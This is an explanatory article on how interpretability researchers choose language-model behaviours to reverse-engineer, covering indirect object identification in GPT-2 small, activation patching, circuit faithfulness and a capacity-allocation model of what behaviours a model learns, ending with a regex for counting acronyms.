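# Choosing which language model behaviours to reverse-engineer

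## Background: what is being explained, and the first published criteria

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts inside a neural network compute its outputs. Research on language models usually examines one behaviour at a time. A behaviour is what a model does on a stated set of inputs, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) divides the usual workflow into three steps. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it, and a measure of how strongly the model shows it. They then describe the model as a graph of connected components, and finally prune the graph until only the parts that produce the behaviour remain. Software now does much of the pruning, but people still choose the behaviour. That choice matters a lot because some behaviours come from a short procedure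 that a person can read off the model's internals, while others seem to come from a great many small statistical rules that nobody can summarise.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters so that the tokens that really did come next get higher probabilities. The quantity that training lowers is the loss. For a single token it is

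$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{the token that came next}),$$

so with natural logarithms a probability of 49% for the right token costs about 0.71, and a probability of 1% costs about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all the text. A regularity that turns up on every other page therefore affects the parameters far more than one that turns up in a handful of documents. The loss also depends only on the probabilities, so two internal methods that give the same probabilities get the same loss.

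Much of the early work on choosing behaviours concerned GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 117 million parameters. Much of its appeal is that it is far smaller than current models, so experiments on it take little compute. Researchers have already studied its internals many times.

Like most language models it is a transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the components of a transformer as sharing one channel, the residual stream. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers, and every layer reads that list and adds something to it:

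$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through that layer, after the attention part has added its output.

The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. Each head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of values from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part applies a non-linear function to the contents of each position separately. Roughly speaking, heads move information between positions, and MLP layers transform it and retrieve facts.

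After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Since every component only adds to a running sum, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed.

### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), a behaviour that became the field's standard example. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small puts a high probability on "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The team generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random places, objects and single-token names.

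The rule they proposed for GPT-2 small is to list the names so far, strike out any that appears more than once, and output what remains. As a program it takes one line:

```python
def ioi(names):
    return [n for n in names if names.count(n) == 1]

ioi(["John", "Mary", "John"])   # gives ["Mary"]
```

To measure the behaviour they used the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This has a convenient meaning. Softmax divides both names' probabilities by the same total, so the total cancels:

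$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \log \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}.$$

Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must go to words other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores. Researchers usually want this, because any part of the model that merely favours a person's name at this point in the sentence raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. The logit difference therefore measures only the choice between the two people.

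The measure affects how good the model looks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI, far below 99.3%. Different prompts may explain some of the gap. Stricter scoring may explain some too, since ranking "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary is harder than ranking it above "John". The claim that "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is incomplete without a specified dataset and metric.

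GPT-2 small's behaviour here also differs from the pattern in its training text. Alexandre Variengien's *An introduction to language model interpretability*, a guide for newcomers at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI study, calls the pattern the target feature and the model's approximation to it the behaviour. In this case, the target feature is that a plausible recipient follows "gave a drink to", and the behaviour is roughly "look for a name that has not been repeated". In ordinary prose the two match often enough for the approximation to lower the loss.

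Wang and colleagues made the text mention Mary twice by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story. A human reader would still expect John to give the drink to Mary, but GPT-2 small now preferred John in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, so that Mary was the only name that occurred once, the error rate fell to 0.4%. Repetition therefore drives much of the result, but the one-line program is still only a rough description of the model's behaviour. When both names are repeated, the program returns an empty list, while GPT-2 small still chose Mary about three times in four. Wang and colleagues did not fully work out why.

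### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, and the main classes correspond to the steps of the rule. Duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the names they attend to into the output.

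The main tool behind findings of this kind is activation patching. An activation is the value a component produces while the model runs, and patching replaces it with the value from a run on different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect. They run the model on one prompt and save the activations, then run it on the other while replacing a chosen component's activation with the saved value. If the output shifts, that component carries information about the difference between the prompts. Setting a component's activation to zero is cruder, because it removes everything the component contributes, including what is unrelated to the question.

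Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the output requires two heads, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one visibly damages the output. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting only one does nothing.

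The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the names and their positions stay the same but the correct answer changes, so patching traces whatever marks the recipient. If the second "John" becomes "Alice", no name repeats, so patching traces the detection of repeated names. Several of the criteria below are based on how easy IOI makes it to build pairs like these.

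*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends scoring patched runs by logit difference, partly because this can reveal components that make the right answer less likely. The IOI circuit contains some of these components.

Researchers test a candidate circuit's faithfulness by measuring how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit is working. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside the circuit by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences that mention three unrelated names. They didn't average over IOI sentences because that average would still carry the information that some name had been repeated. The circuit's mean logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they calculated that it kept 87% of the performance, although it failed their hardest tests.

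Faithfulness has other definitions. Khadka compares the full next-token distributions of the circuit and the model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. This is a broader demand than keeping Mary ahead of John, since a circuit could preserve the gap between the names and lose the information that a name should come next at all.

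### Two early checklists

In 2022, shortly before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research asked the public for more behaviours to study. The call, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, set three conditions. The task should arise in the training text, and ideally a regular expression (a text search pattern) should find every instance. A simple heuristic should exist for the task, ideally one that a Python function can carry out. GPT-2 small should implement that heuristic.

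Redwood's example of a suitable behaviour was making acronyms. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", GPT-2 small continues with "BGA". A search for capitalised words followed by an opening bracket finds the relevant text. The heuristic is to take the first letter of each capitalised word and then close the bracket. Redwood allowed the heuristic to fail sometimes, because real acronyms do not always follow it. IOI met the conditions less well, because no search pattern cleanly finds sentences in which someone gives something to somebody. Redwood judged that acronyms and induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, met the conditions best.

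Other tasks on Redwood's list included subject–verb agreement, email addresses built from a person's name, and citation numbers that go up by one. Researchers have since published GPT-2 small circuits for some of the listed tasks, and Khadka's test set draws on those for acronyms and subject–verb agreement. One reader responded to the call with prompts like "If today is Friday, tomorrow is", and Gould, Ho and colleagues found in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* that just two attention heads can perform most of the computation for this task.

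Neel Nanda, a co-author of both patching papers above, wrote a similar list for newcomers to the field soon after the IOI paper appeared. He recommended tasks that are somewhat algorithmic, come up often in training, have a single-token answer, and offer two natural options, one right and one wrong. He then suggested finding the smallest model that can do the task and starting there. He meant these as problems to learn on, and acknowledged that the real aim is to work on less cherry-picked ones.

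| Criterion | Asked for by | What it gives the researcher | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arises in the training text, preferably often | Both | A reason to expect that training shaped the model to do it | The model, through its training |
| A regular expression finds it | Redwood | A count of instances and a supply of natural examples | Convenience |
| A short rule handles most cases | Both | A hypothesis to look for in the internals | The task, and the model only if it uses the rule |
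| A program can apply the rule | Redwood | Expected answers for any number of prompts | Convenience |
| The model does it | Both | Something to explain | The model |
| The answer is one token | Nanda | A single prediction to trace back | Mostly convenience |
| There are two natural options | Nanda | A meaningful logit difference and matched prompt pairs | Convenience |
| The model is the smallest that can do it | Nanda; Redwood simply fixed on GPT-2 small | Fewer parts and cheaper experiments | Convenience, at the price of changing which model the result describes |

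The requirement that the task come up in training matters because a model will produce something for any input, including inputs unlike anything it saw in training, and the result can be an accident. Variengien's example is text-ada-001, a small OpenAI model that responds to the string "This&is&a&sentence&" by repeating it in a loop. Probably no feature of internet text corresponds to this, and the model is falling back on a general tendency to repeat. Someone looking for the "ampersand circuit" would be studying a side effect. How a model handles a task depends both on how often the task comes up and on how much loss each extra bit of machinery would save. Variengien draws this trade-off as a curve of loss against complexity.

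The weakest point in Redwood's list is the word "implements". It sounds like a claim about the model's internals, but the call requires only that the model's output correlate with the heuristic's answer. A model that had learned several hundred special cases instead of one short rule could pass that test. The test is a reasonable filter, since nobody can inspect the internals before starting the project, but passing it doesn't show that the model uses such a rule.

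Recent evidence suggests that models can perform a task equally well using different components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested IOI on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. All six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% right, but the smallest set of heads that carried the answer contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. The models may well use variations of one algorithm, but their accuracy scores would not have revealed even this difference.

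Researchers can relax the convenience criteria when they have a substitute. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts like "The war lasted from 1812 to 18", where any later year is correct. Because there are many right and wrong answers, they compared the total probability of the years that fit with the total for the years that don't. The requirement for single-token answers is somewhat harder to relax, because once a model has produced the first piece of a long name, the remaining pieces are much easier to predict and may come from simpler circuits. A score over the whole name can therefore mix several mechanisms.

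Starting with the smallest capable model makes it easier to get a result, but the explanation may not carry over to a larger one. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that it also had a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output for IOI, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

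## The loss-complexity curve and how a model spends its capacity

A regularity can be common in the training text and still leave no readable algorithm in the model, because all regularities compete for the same parameters. Variengien's guide, originally training material for REMIX, a Redwood Research training programme, contains a toy model of this competition. It treats the training text as a set of separate target features. One is that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Another is that a name used as an indirect object has usually appeared earlier in the text. Each target feature accounts for part of the training loss, so the total is a sum weighted by frequency:

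$$L = \sum_i f_i\,\ell_i(c_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is how often feature $i$ comes up, $c_i$ is the capacity the model uses for it, and $\ell_i(c_i)$ is the lowest average loss per occurrence that any implementation of that size can reach. The graph of $\ell_i$ is the feature's loss-complexity curve, and each point on it is a possible behaviour that imitates the same target feature more or less accurately. A bigger model has more capacity to divide among features. A different architecture changes the curves, because some implementations then need less capacity and others need more.

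### Three shapes of curve

For a memorised pair like "Barack Obama", the curve is a step. Loss drops once the model has stored the association, and little further improvement is possible. A model with spare capacity could learn to recognise the contexts in which the full name "Barack Hussein Obama II" appears, but this would use a lot of capacity and reduce loss very little.

For the choice between "is" and "was", loss falls gradually as complexity increases. The right verb depends on vague cues such as the likely tense of the passage, and nobody knows how to write the rule as a short program. A small model can use the frequencies of word pairs and a larger one can add more statistical cues, but no clean procedure ever replaces them. Variengien puts the simulation of a human brain at the far, unrealistic end of the scale.

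The third shape has a sharp bend. Loss falls steeply until the model can implement some simple algorithm, then stays nearly flat. Variengien's example is IOI, where the answer is already in the text, so a procedure for retrieving it does far better than memorised statistics about names.

Variengien suggests three questions for choosing a behaviour: how important the target feature is in the training data, what shape its loss-complexity curve has, and where on that curve the behaviour falls, given the model's size, its inductive bias and the feature's importance. The third matters most. The ideal candidate has a curve with a simple algorithm somewhere on it, and a model that is at that point. Nobody can draw the whole curve for a natural behaviour, so researchers guess which heuristics would be available at each level of complexity.

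### The common price of capacity

The toy model can be made precise with a little calculus. Suppose training finds the best possible division of a total budget $B$. It then minimises $\sum_i f_i \ell_i(c_i)$ subject to $\sum_i c_i \le B$. Extra capacity never raises the loss, so the best division uses all of it, and the standard method is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint:

$$\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i(c_i) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i c_i - B\Big).$$

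Setting the derivative with respect to each $c_i$ to zero gives

$$-f_i\,\ell_i'(c_i) = \lambda.$$

The left side is the loss that one more unit of capacity would save on feature $i$. The right side, $\lambda$, is the same for every feature, so the savings must be equal when capacity is divided in the best way. Suppose they weren't, and one more unit would save 5 bits per million tokens on one feature, while taking a unit away from another would add only 2. Moving the unit would lower the total loss by 3 bits per million tokens, so the original division wasn't the best one. With a larger budget, the most valuable uses of capacity are already covered, so the next unit saves less and $\lambda$ falls.

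Variengien equates a feature's importance with its frequency. The allocation equation suggests that frequency times the loss saved is a better definition, because a very common feature with a flat curve should get no capacity. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on data that was half English and varied the other half. When the other half was Russian, or more English written in a separate vocabulary, the model's progress on the original English half fell behind that of a model trained only on English. When the other half was random tokens, its progress on English kept up. The random tokens were as frequent as the Russian ones, but they can't be predicted, so using capacity on them would gain nothing. As the allocation equation predicts, Howe and Wingate concluded that capacity goes to the data with the most recognisable structure,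 rather than following frequency or loss alone.

### Partial shares, and all or nothing

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, solved this kind of problem for a case in which capacity has an exact definition. Their network has $D$ embedding dimensions and more than $D$ input features to represent. It assigns each feature a vector $W_i$, and the feature's capacity is

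$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a dimension to itself, so $C_i = 1$. Two features with equally long vectors along a single shared dimension have $C_i = 1/2$ each. The capacities of all the features add up to at most $D$. Capacity here means a share of the embedding dimensions, not the length of a program, so applying the results to algorithms takes an extra step.

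Since each share lies between 0 and 1, the best allocation has three cases:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \ge -\lambda \;\;\text{if } C_i = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = -\lambda \;\;\text{if } 0 < C_i < 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \le -\lambda \;\;\text{if } C_i = 1.$$

The network gives a feature no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less, per unit of capacity, than a threshold shared by all features. It gives a feature a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces the loss by more than that threshold. Every other feature gets part of a dimension, up to the point where the reduction per unit has fallen exactly to the threshold. Scherlis and colleagues point out that this derivation assumes only that more capacity never increases the loss and that each permitted allocation can be achieved by some network. The conditions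 therefore also apply to other measures of capacity that satisfy both assumptions.

To get an explicit formula, they studied a network that must compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, which is large for sparse inputs, those that are usually zero. Write $n_i$ for the squared length of $W_i$. The expected loss is then

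$$\sum_i \Big[(k-1)(v_i - n_i)^2 + 2n_i^2\Big(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\Big)\Big].$$

Its slope with respect to $C_i$ is $-2(n_i/C_i)^2$. All partly represented features must have the same slope, so they must have the same ratio $n_i/C_i$. Call this ratio $t$; the price is then $\lambda = 2t^2$. Choosing the best length for each vector and substituting $n_i = tC_i$ gives, for $k > 3$,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{t} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

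cut off at 0 and 1. As an illustration, take inputs that are zero eight times out of nine and otherwise $+3$ or $-3$, so that $k = 9$. A feature needs an importance of at least $t/4$ to get any capacity, gets a third of a dimension at $t/2$, and has a whole dimension from $t$ upwards.

When $k$ is 3 or less, partial shares disappear and the $D$ most important features get one dimension each, because each increment of capacity now reduces a feature's loss by more than the one before. Suppose two equally important features each have loss $1 - c^2$ and share one unit of capacity. An equal split leaves a total loss of $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$, while giving the whole unit to one feature leaves $0 + 1 = 1$. The equal split satisfies the condition that both features have the same marginal return, but it is the worst division. After any small shift away from it, a further shift in the same direction lowers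 the loss.

This seems relevant to algorithms with several parts, although the mathematics of embedding dimensions doesn't establish it. In the IOI circuit, heads that detect the second "John" don't affect the choice of name until later heads act on their signal. The first part of such an algorithm would reduce the loss only slightly by itself and the last part would reduce it a lot, so the algorithm would have increasing returns.

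The opposite case, smooth diminishing returns, also has a simple solution. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on tasks such as squaring a number and found that the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons a task occupied. If two tasks have losses $a/n_1$ and $b/n_2$, equal marginal savings require $a/n_1^2 = b/n_2^2$, so $n_1/n_2 = \sqrt{a/b}$ however many neurons there are in total. A feature ten times as frequent therefore gets about three times as many neurons. Every task gains neurons as the network grows, without a threshold to reach first. Song and colleagues observed constant ratios in networks trained on two squaring tasks at once. For a behaviour with a curve like this, there may be no model size at which its mechanism is complete.

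### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a model with no mechanism for a target feature has a loss of 5.0 bits per occurrence of that feature. A crude heuristic that uses 1 unit of capacity reduces the loss to 3.0 bits. A simple algorithm that uses 4 units in total reduces it to 0.5 bits. Adding refinements for unusual cases reduces it to 0.3 bits but raises the total to 50 units.

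If the feature comes up 100 times per million tokens, each step saves the following per unit of capacity:

- The heuristic saves $100 \times 2.0 / 1 = 200$ bits per million tokens.
- Going on to the algorithm saves $100 \times 2.5 / 3 \approx 83$.
- The refinements save $100 \times 0.2 / 46 \approx 0.43$.

The best allocation includes a step if its saving exceeds the threshold. At 10 occurrences per million, the three savings fall to 20, 8.3 and 0.043.

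| Price of capacity ($\lambda$) | 100 occurrences per million | 10 occurrences per million |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Heuristic only | Nothing |
| 50 | Algorithm | Nothing |
| 0.3 | Algorithm and refinements | Algorithm |

So the algorithm is cleanly visible only in a middle range of model sizes. In a small model, where capacity is scarce and the penalty for using it is high, the researcher finds a crude rule or nothing. In a large model the algorithm may still be present, but it takes up 4 units of capacity out of 50, and the other 46 hold special cases that affect the output on some of the same prompts. The model with the lowest capacity penalty therefore has the lowest loss and the messiest explanation. The same model can be in the right range for one feature and outside it for another. At a capacity penalty of 0.3, for example, the rarer feature has the cleaner mechanism.

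The window can also be expressed in frequencies. If each unit of capacity must save at least 50, this curve predicts that the model learns nothing below 25 occurrences per million and only the heuristic between 25 and 60. The algorithm appears at 60, and the refinements at about 11,500. The sharper the bend in the curve, the wider the window. Here the saving per unit drops by a factor of about 190 between the algorithm and the refinements, so a researcher can misjudge the frequency considerably and still expect the algorithm. A curve like the one for "is" and "was" has no comparable window because it has no comparable drop.

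The heuristic stage disappears if the 1-unit heuristic reduces the loss only to 4.5 bits. At 100 occurrences, the heuristic then saves 50 bits per unit, while moving from it to the algorithm saves 133 bits per unit. Because the later units save more than the first, stopping at the heuristic is never best. The best allocation jumps from nothing to the full algorithm once the saving required per unit of capacity drops below the average over all 4 units, $100 \times 4.5/4 = 112.5$ bits. Whether a model passes through a crude version of a behaviour before reaching the algorithm therefore depends on how much the crude version reduces the loss.

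### Thresholds in trained language models

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested the allocation mathematics on actual language models. They mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies that gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In their theory, a model's capacity $M$ is the number of bits of information it holds about its data. Storing one bit of a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. The loss on web text follows a power law, $A M^{-\alpha}$ plus a constant, so the next bit reduces it by $A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, which shrinks as $M$ grows. An ideal learner would use all its capacity on web text until another bit of web text reduced the loss no more than a bit of biography would, and only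 then start storing the biographies.

A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, got almost nothing right when the biographies made up 25% or less of the text, and improved steadily once they exceeded 30%. More training barely helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Experiments also supported a stranger prediction, that removing some of the biographies can raise accuracy. If their total share of the text stays fixed, each remaining biography appears more often, which can lift them all above the threshold. For a model with 410 million parameters and a set of 1.28 million biographies, keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

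Under the theory, the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing should fall with model size as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha \approx 0.283$ from the web-text loss, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283, and they observed 1.152. A tenfold larger model should therefore learn facts that are about 19 times rarer using the predicted exponent, or 14 times rarer using the observed one. If the loss reduction needed to justify using a unit of capacity falls at these rates, the window in the invented example would cover roughly a sixty- to hundredfold range of model sizes.

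Facts are the easy case because each one is a small, separate step. Gu and colleagues also tried a task with a rule, calculating the slope of the line through two points, and saw similar sudden transitions. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, giving about 99 million possible questions, so the models can't have memorised them all. However, the test scored only final answers, which a model could get right using either one algorithm or many overlapping rules.

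Frequency can matter even when the algorithm stays the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tests how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Both models decoded a shift of 13, by far the most common in a large web corpus, significantly better than a shift of 2, which is rare. The same algorithm handles every shift, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both. But GPT-4 did even better on shifts of 1 and 3, which are much less common than 13, so frequency alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

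Models don't always drop features that fall below the threshold, either. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) distinguish between weak superposition, where a network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the others, and strong superposition, where it represents all of them with overlapping vectors. They examined the output layers of four families of open models, including GPT-2, treating each vocabulary token as a feature. They found strong superposition, with rare tokens represented along with common ones. In their toy model of this regime, the most frequent features had longer vectors that interfered less with one another, so a feature's importance affected how well it was represented more than whether it was represented at all.

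This probably weakens the all-or-nothing picture more for vocabulary and facts than for algorithms. A blurred vector for a rare word is still useful, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an algorithm. The evidence from output layers doesn't settle the question, because it concerns how models represent tokens, not how they compute with them.

### How well training allocates capacity

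The idea that a model trades complexity for lower loss at the same rate across all its behaviours assumes that training finds the best division of capacity. Howe and Wingate built a case where it doesn't. They gave a model several copies of the same vocabulary under different token numbers, and wrote each stretch of training text in one of the copies. The copies are statistically identical, so the best solution is to learn English once and apply it to all of them, but the models learned largely separate machinery for each. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach a given loss as one trained on a single vocabulary. Across models from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, more copies also led to a higher final loss.

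The shared solution exists. When Howe and Wingate started each copy of a word with the same vector, training kept pace with the single-vocabulary model. From an ordinary random start, the model never reached that solution. Adding passages in which the same text appeared in two vocabularies helped only when there were many copies and plenty of translated text. Otherwise, the models learned to translate between vocabularies almost perfectly but still kept separate machinery for each.

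This means that a model may not have learned a particular implementation of a behaviour, even if it would use little capacity, and that different circuits may produce the same text pattern in different contexts. Training choices can also cause duplication. Variengien gives the example of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and tends to produce spare copies of components.

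In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary training could lead a model to apply roughly the same threshold to everything it might learn, keeping only what reduces the loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. In their simplified setting, a network of width $N$ learns a mixture of regression tasks. They prove that the best network keeps the $N$ components with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the loss that the component saves. The threshold is in effect the utility of the weakest component kept. If a component for a rare task falls below this threshold but briefly gains a place, updates from the common tasks soon overwrite it. The network learns the rare task a little each time it comes up and forgets it in between.

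Because models forget, the timing of examples also matters, and the allocation formula leaves it out. Huang and colleagues added an artificial comparison task to the training text of language models, which had to learn an order among 100 tokens. They kept the task's overall frequency fixed but varied the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task. Larger models retained more between appearances, and their updates from ordinary text interfered less with the task. In a model with a billion parameters, these updates were almost exactly at right angles to the direction that would improve the task, whereas in a model with 20 million they often overlapped with it by chance. So two target features with the same frequency and curve can end up at different points on that curve if one is spread evenly through training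 and the other comes in bursts.

### What counts as complexity

Variengien admits that implementation complexity and the complexity budget are ill-defined, and intends the toy model as a source of intuition. Researchers who work with budgets of this kind have each had to pick a unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, uses a budget of neuron capacity which a growing set of features must share. Others differ in their units and in the returns they find or assume:

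| Work | Unit of capacity | Returns to extra capacity | Resulting allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherlis and colleagues | Share of an embedding dimension | Diminishing for sparse inputs, increasing for dense ones | Partial shares, or all or nothing |
| Song and colleagues | Neurons | Diminishing | Constant proportions |
| Gu and colleagues | Bits of information about the data | Constant for facts, diminishing for web text | Sudden thresholds |
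| Huang and colleagues | Width of a shared layer | Fixed saving for each component | The highest utilities, in order |

These units all differ from program length, the measure that comes to mind when a researcher writes a behaviour as a line of Python. A rule that is short in Python may need many heads and layers, while a large lookup table may take up little of an MLP layer's capacity. Variengien asks whether the algorithm for adding two-digit numbers is more complex in a transformer than a table of the answers, and researchers can't draw the curve for addition without knowing this. The quantization model, a related proposal in which networks learn discrete skills in order of how often they are used, avoids the problem by treating skills as indivisible chunks. Researchers have also measured a trade-off between loss and complexity in trained networks, but that requires training or dissecting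 the model first.

The toy model's qualitative advice depends less on the unit, because any measure gives a window if it puts the algorithm before a long tail of refinements that use a lot of capacity. The unit does affect whether the algorithm comes first, and in what range of model sizes.

### Shared parts and borrowed behaviour

The formula adds up separate losses and separate costs, as if each target feature had its own machinery. Variengien defends this by arguing that language models seem to have strong gating, so the parts that handle French stay inactive in the middle of an English text. This approximation may often be good enough, but there is clear evidence of interaction in both directions.

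Features can interfere with each other. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, using either short biographies alone or biographies with question-and-answer pairs. With biographies alone, the models recalled 83.8% of the facts in biographical form. When the question-and-answer pairs were added with their own separate vocabulary, this fell to 51.5%, which ordinary competition for capacity could explain. When both formats shared one vocabulary, as they normally would, it fell to 18.8%. This second drop is harder to explain with the toy model, because the facts and formats were the same in both cases.

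Features can also share machinery, so they can take up less capacity than the formula implies. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages and found the same core features for smallness and oppositeness active in each. The model therefore uses capacity on those features only once for all of these languages. Howe and Wingate's small models, trained on English and Chinese, did only slightly better than models that kept the two languages in separate vocabularies, so this sharing may depend on scale or longer training.

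Sharing units with another behaviour can bring a feature into its window. In the invented example, a feature with 10 occurrences per million gets no capacity when each unit must save at least 30 bits, because its heuristic saves 20 bits per unit and its algorithm saves fewer. But if another behaviour already needs 3 of the algorithm's 4 units, the feature needs only one more. That unit saves $10 \times 4.5 = 45$ bits, so the algorithm is worth learning. A researcher who considered only the feature's frequency would have wrongly predicted that the model couldn't compute it.

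Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found sharing of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The two tasks have little in common as language, but both require the model to select one of several words in the text and copy it. The two circuits contained 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belonged to both. The same mover heads did most of the copying in both tasks.

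GPT-2 Medium is poor at Colored Objects, though. It always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The S-inhibition heads, which in IOI steer attention away from the repeated name, were also active here, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of targeting the wrong ones, so they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on four heads to make the circuit act more as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, which shows that the model already had nearly all the components it needed for the task but wasn't using them properly.

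Variengien's last caveat is that when a common target feature F has led a model to learn behaviour B, the model may also run B on a rarer feature G that looks similar, even though B approximates G badly. Colored Objects could be such a case, with the model using a general mechanism for copying one of several options in place of a more specific one. This is only a plausible reading of Merullo and colleagues' result, because they didn't measure how often either pattern occurs in the training text.

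A borrowed behaviour is a bad choice for a researcher who reasons from the curve. Because training shaped the mechanism for F, the researcher can infer little about what the model does from the frequency of G or the best algorithm for G. Systematic errors are one warning sign, especially errors that would be correct answers to a more common kind of prompt. Researchers can respond by testing the model on neighbouring tasks before settling on a description of the behaviour, and by estimating the importance of the broadest pattern that the same mechanism seems to serve.

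## Estimating how much the behaviour matters in training

A behaviour's importance is its frequency multiplied by the loss it saves at each occurrence, so a researcher needs to estimate both. Rough estimates are often enough because a model may learn the same simple algorithm over a wide range of frequencies, as in the worked example above.

### Counting with a search pattern

Acronyms are an easy case because their form gives them away. A few lines of Python can count them:

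```python
import re

pattern = re.compile(r"((?:[A-Z][a-z]+ ){2,})\(([A-Z]{2,})\)")

def count_acronyms(text):
    hits = pattern.findall(text)
    right = [a for words, a in hits
             if a == "".join(w[0] for w in words.split())]
    return len(hits), len(right)
```

The program counts the bracketed acronyms that follow a run of capitalised words, then counts how many of them match the words' initials. The phrase "the Big Government Agency (BGA)" adds one to both counts. If the phrase opens a sentence, the program includes the T of "The" in the initials and counts a mismatch. It misses "Department of Justice (DOJ)" because "of" is in lower case. Reading fifty of the acronyms it counted, along with some of the text it skipped, gives an idea of how much these errors matter.

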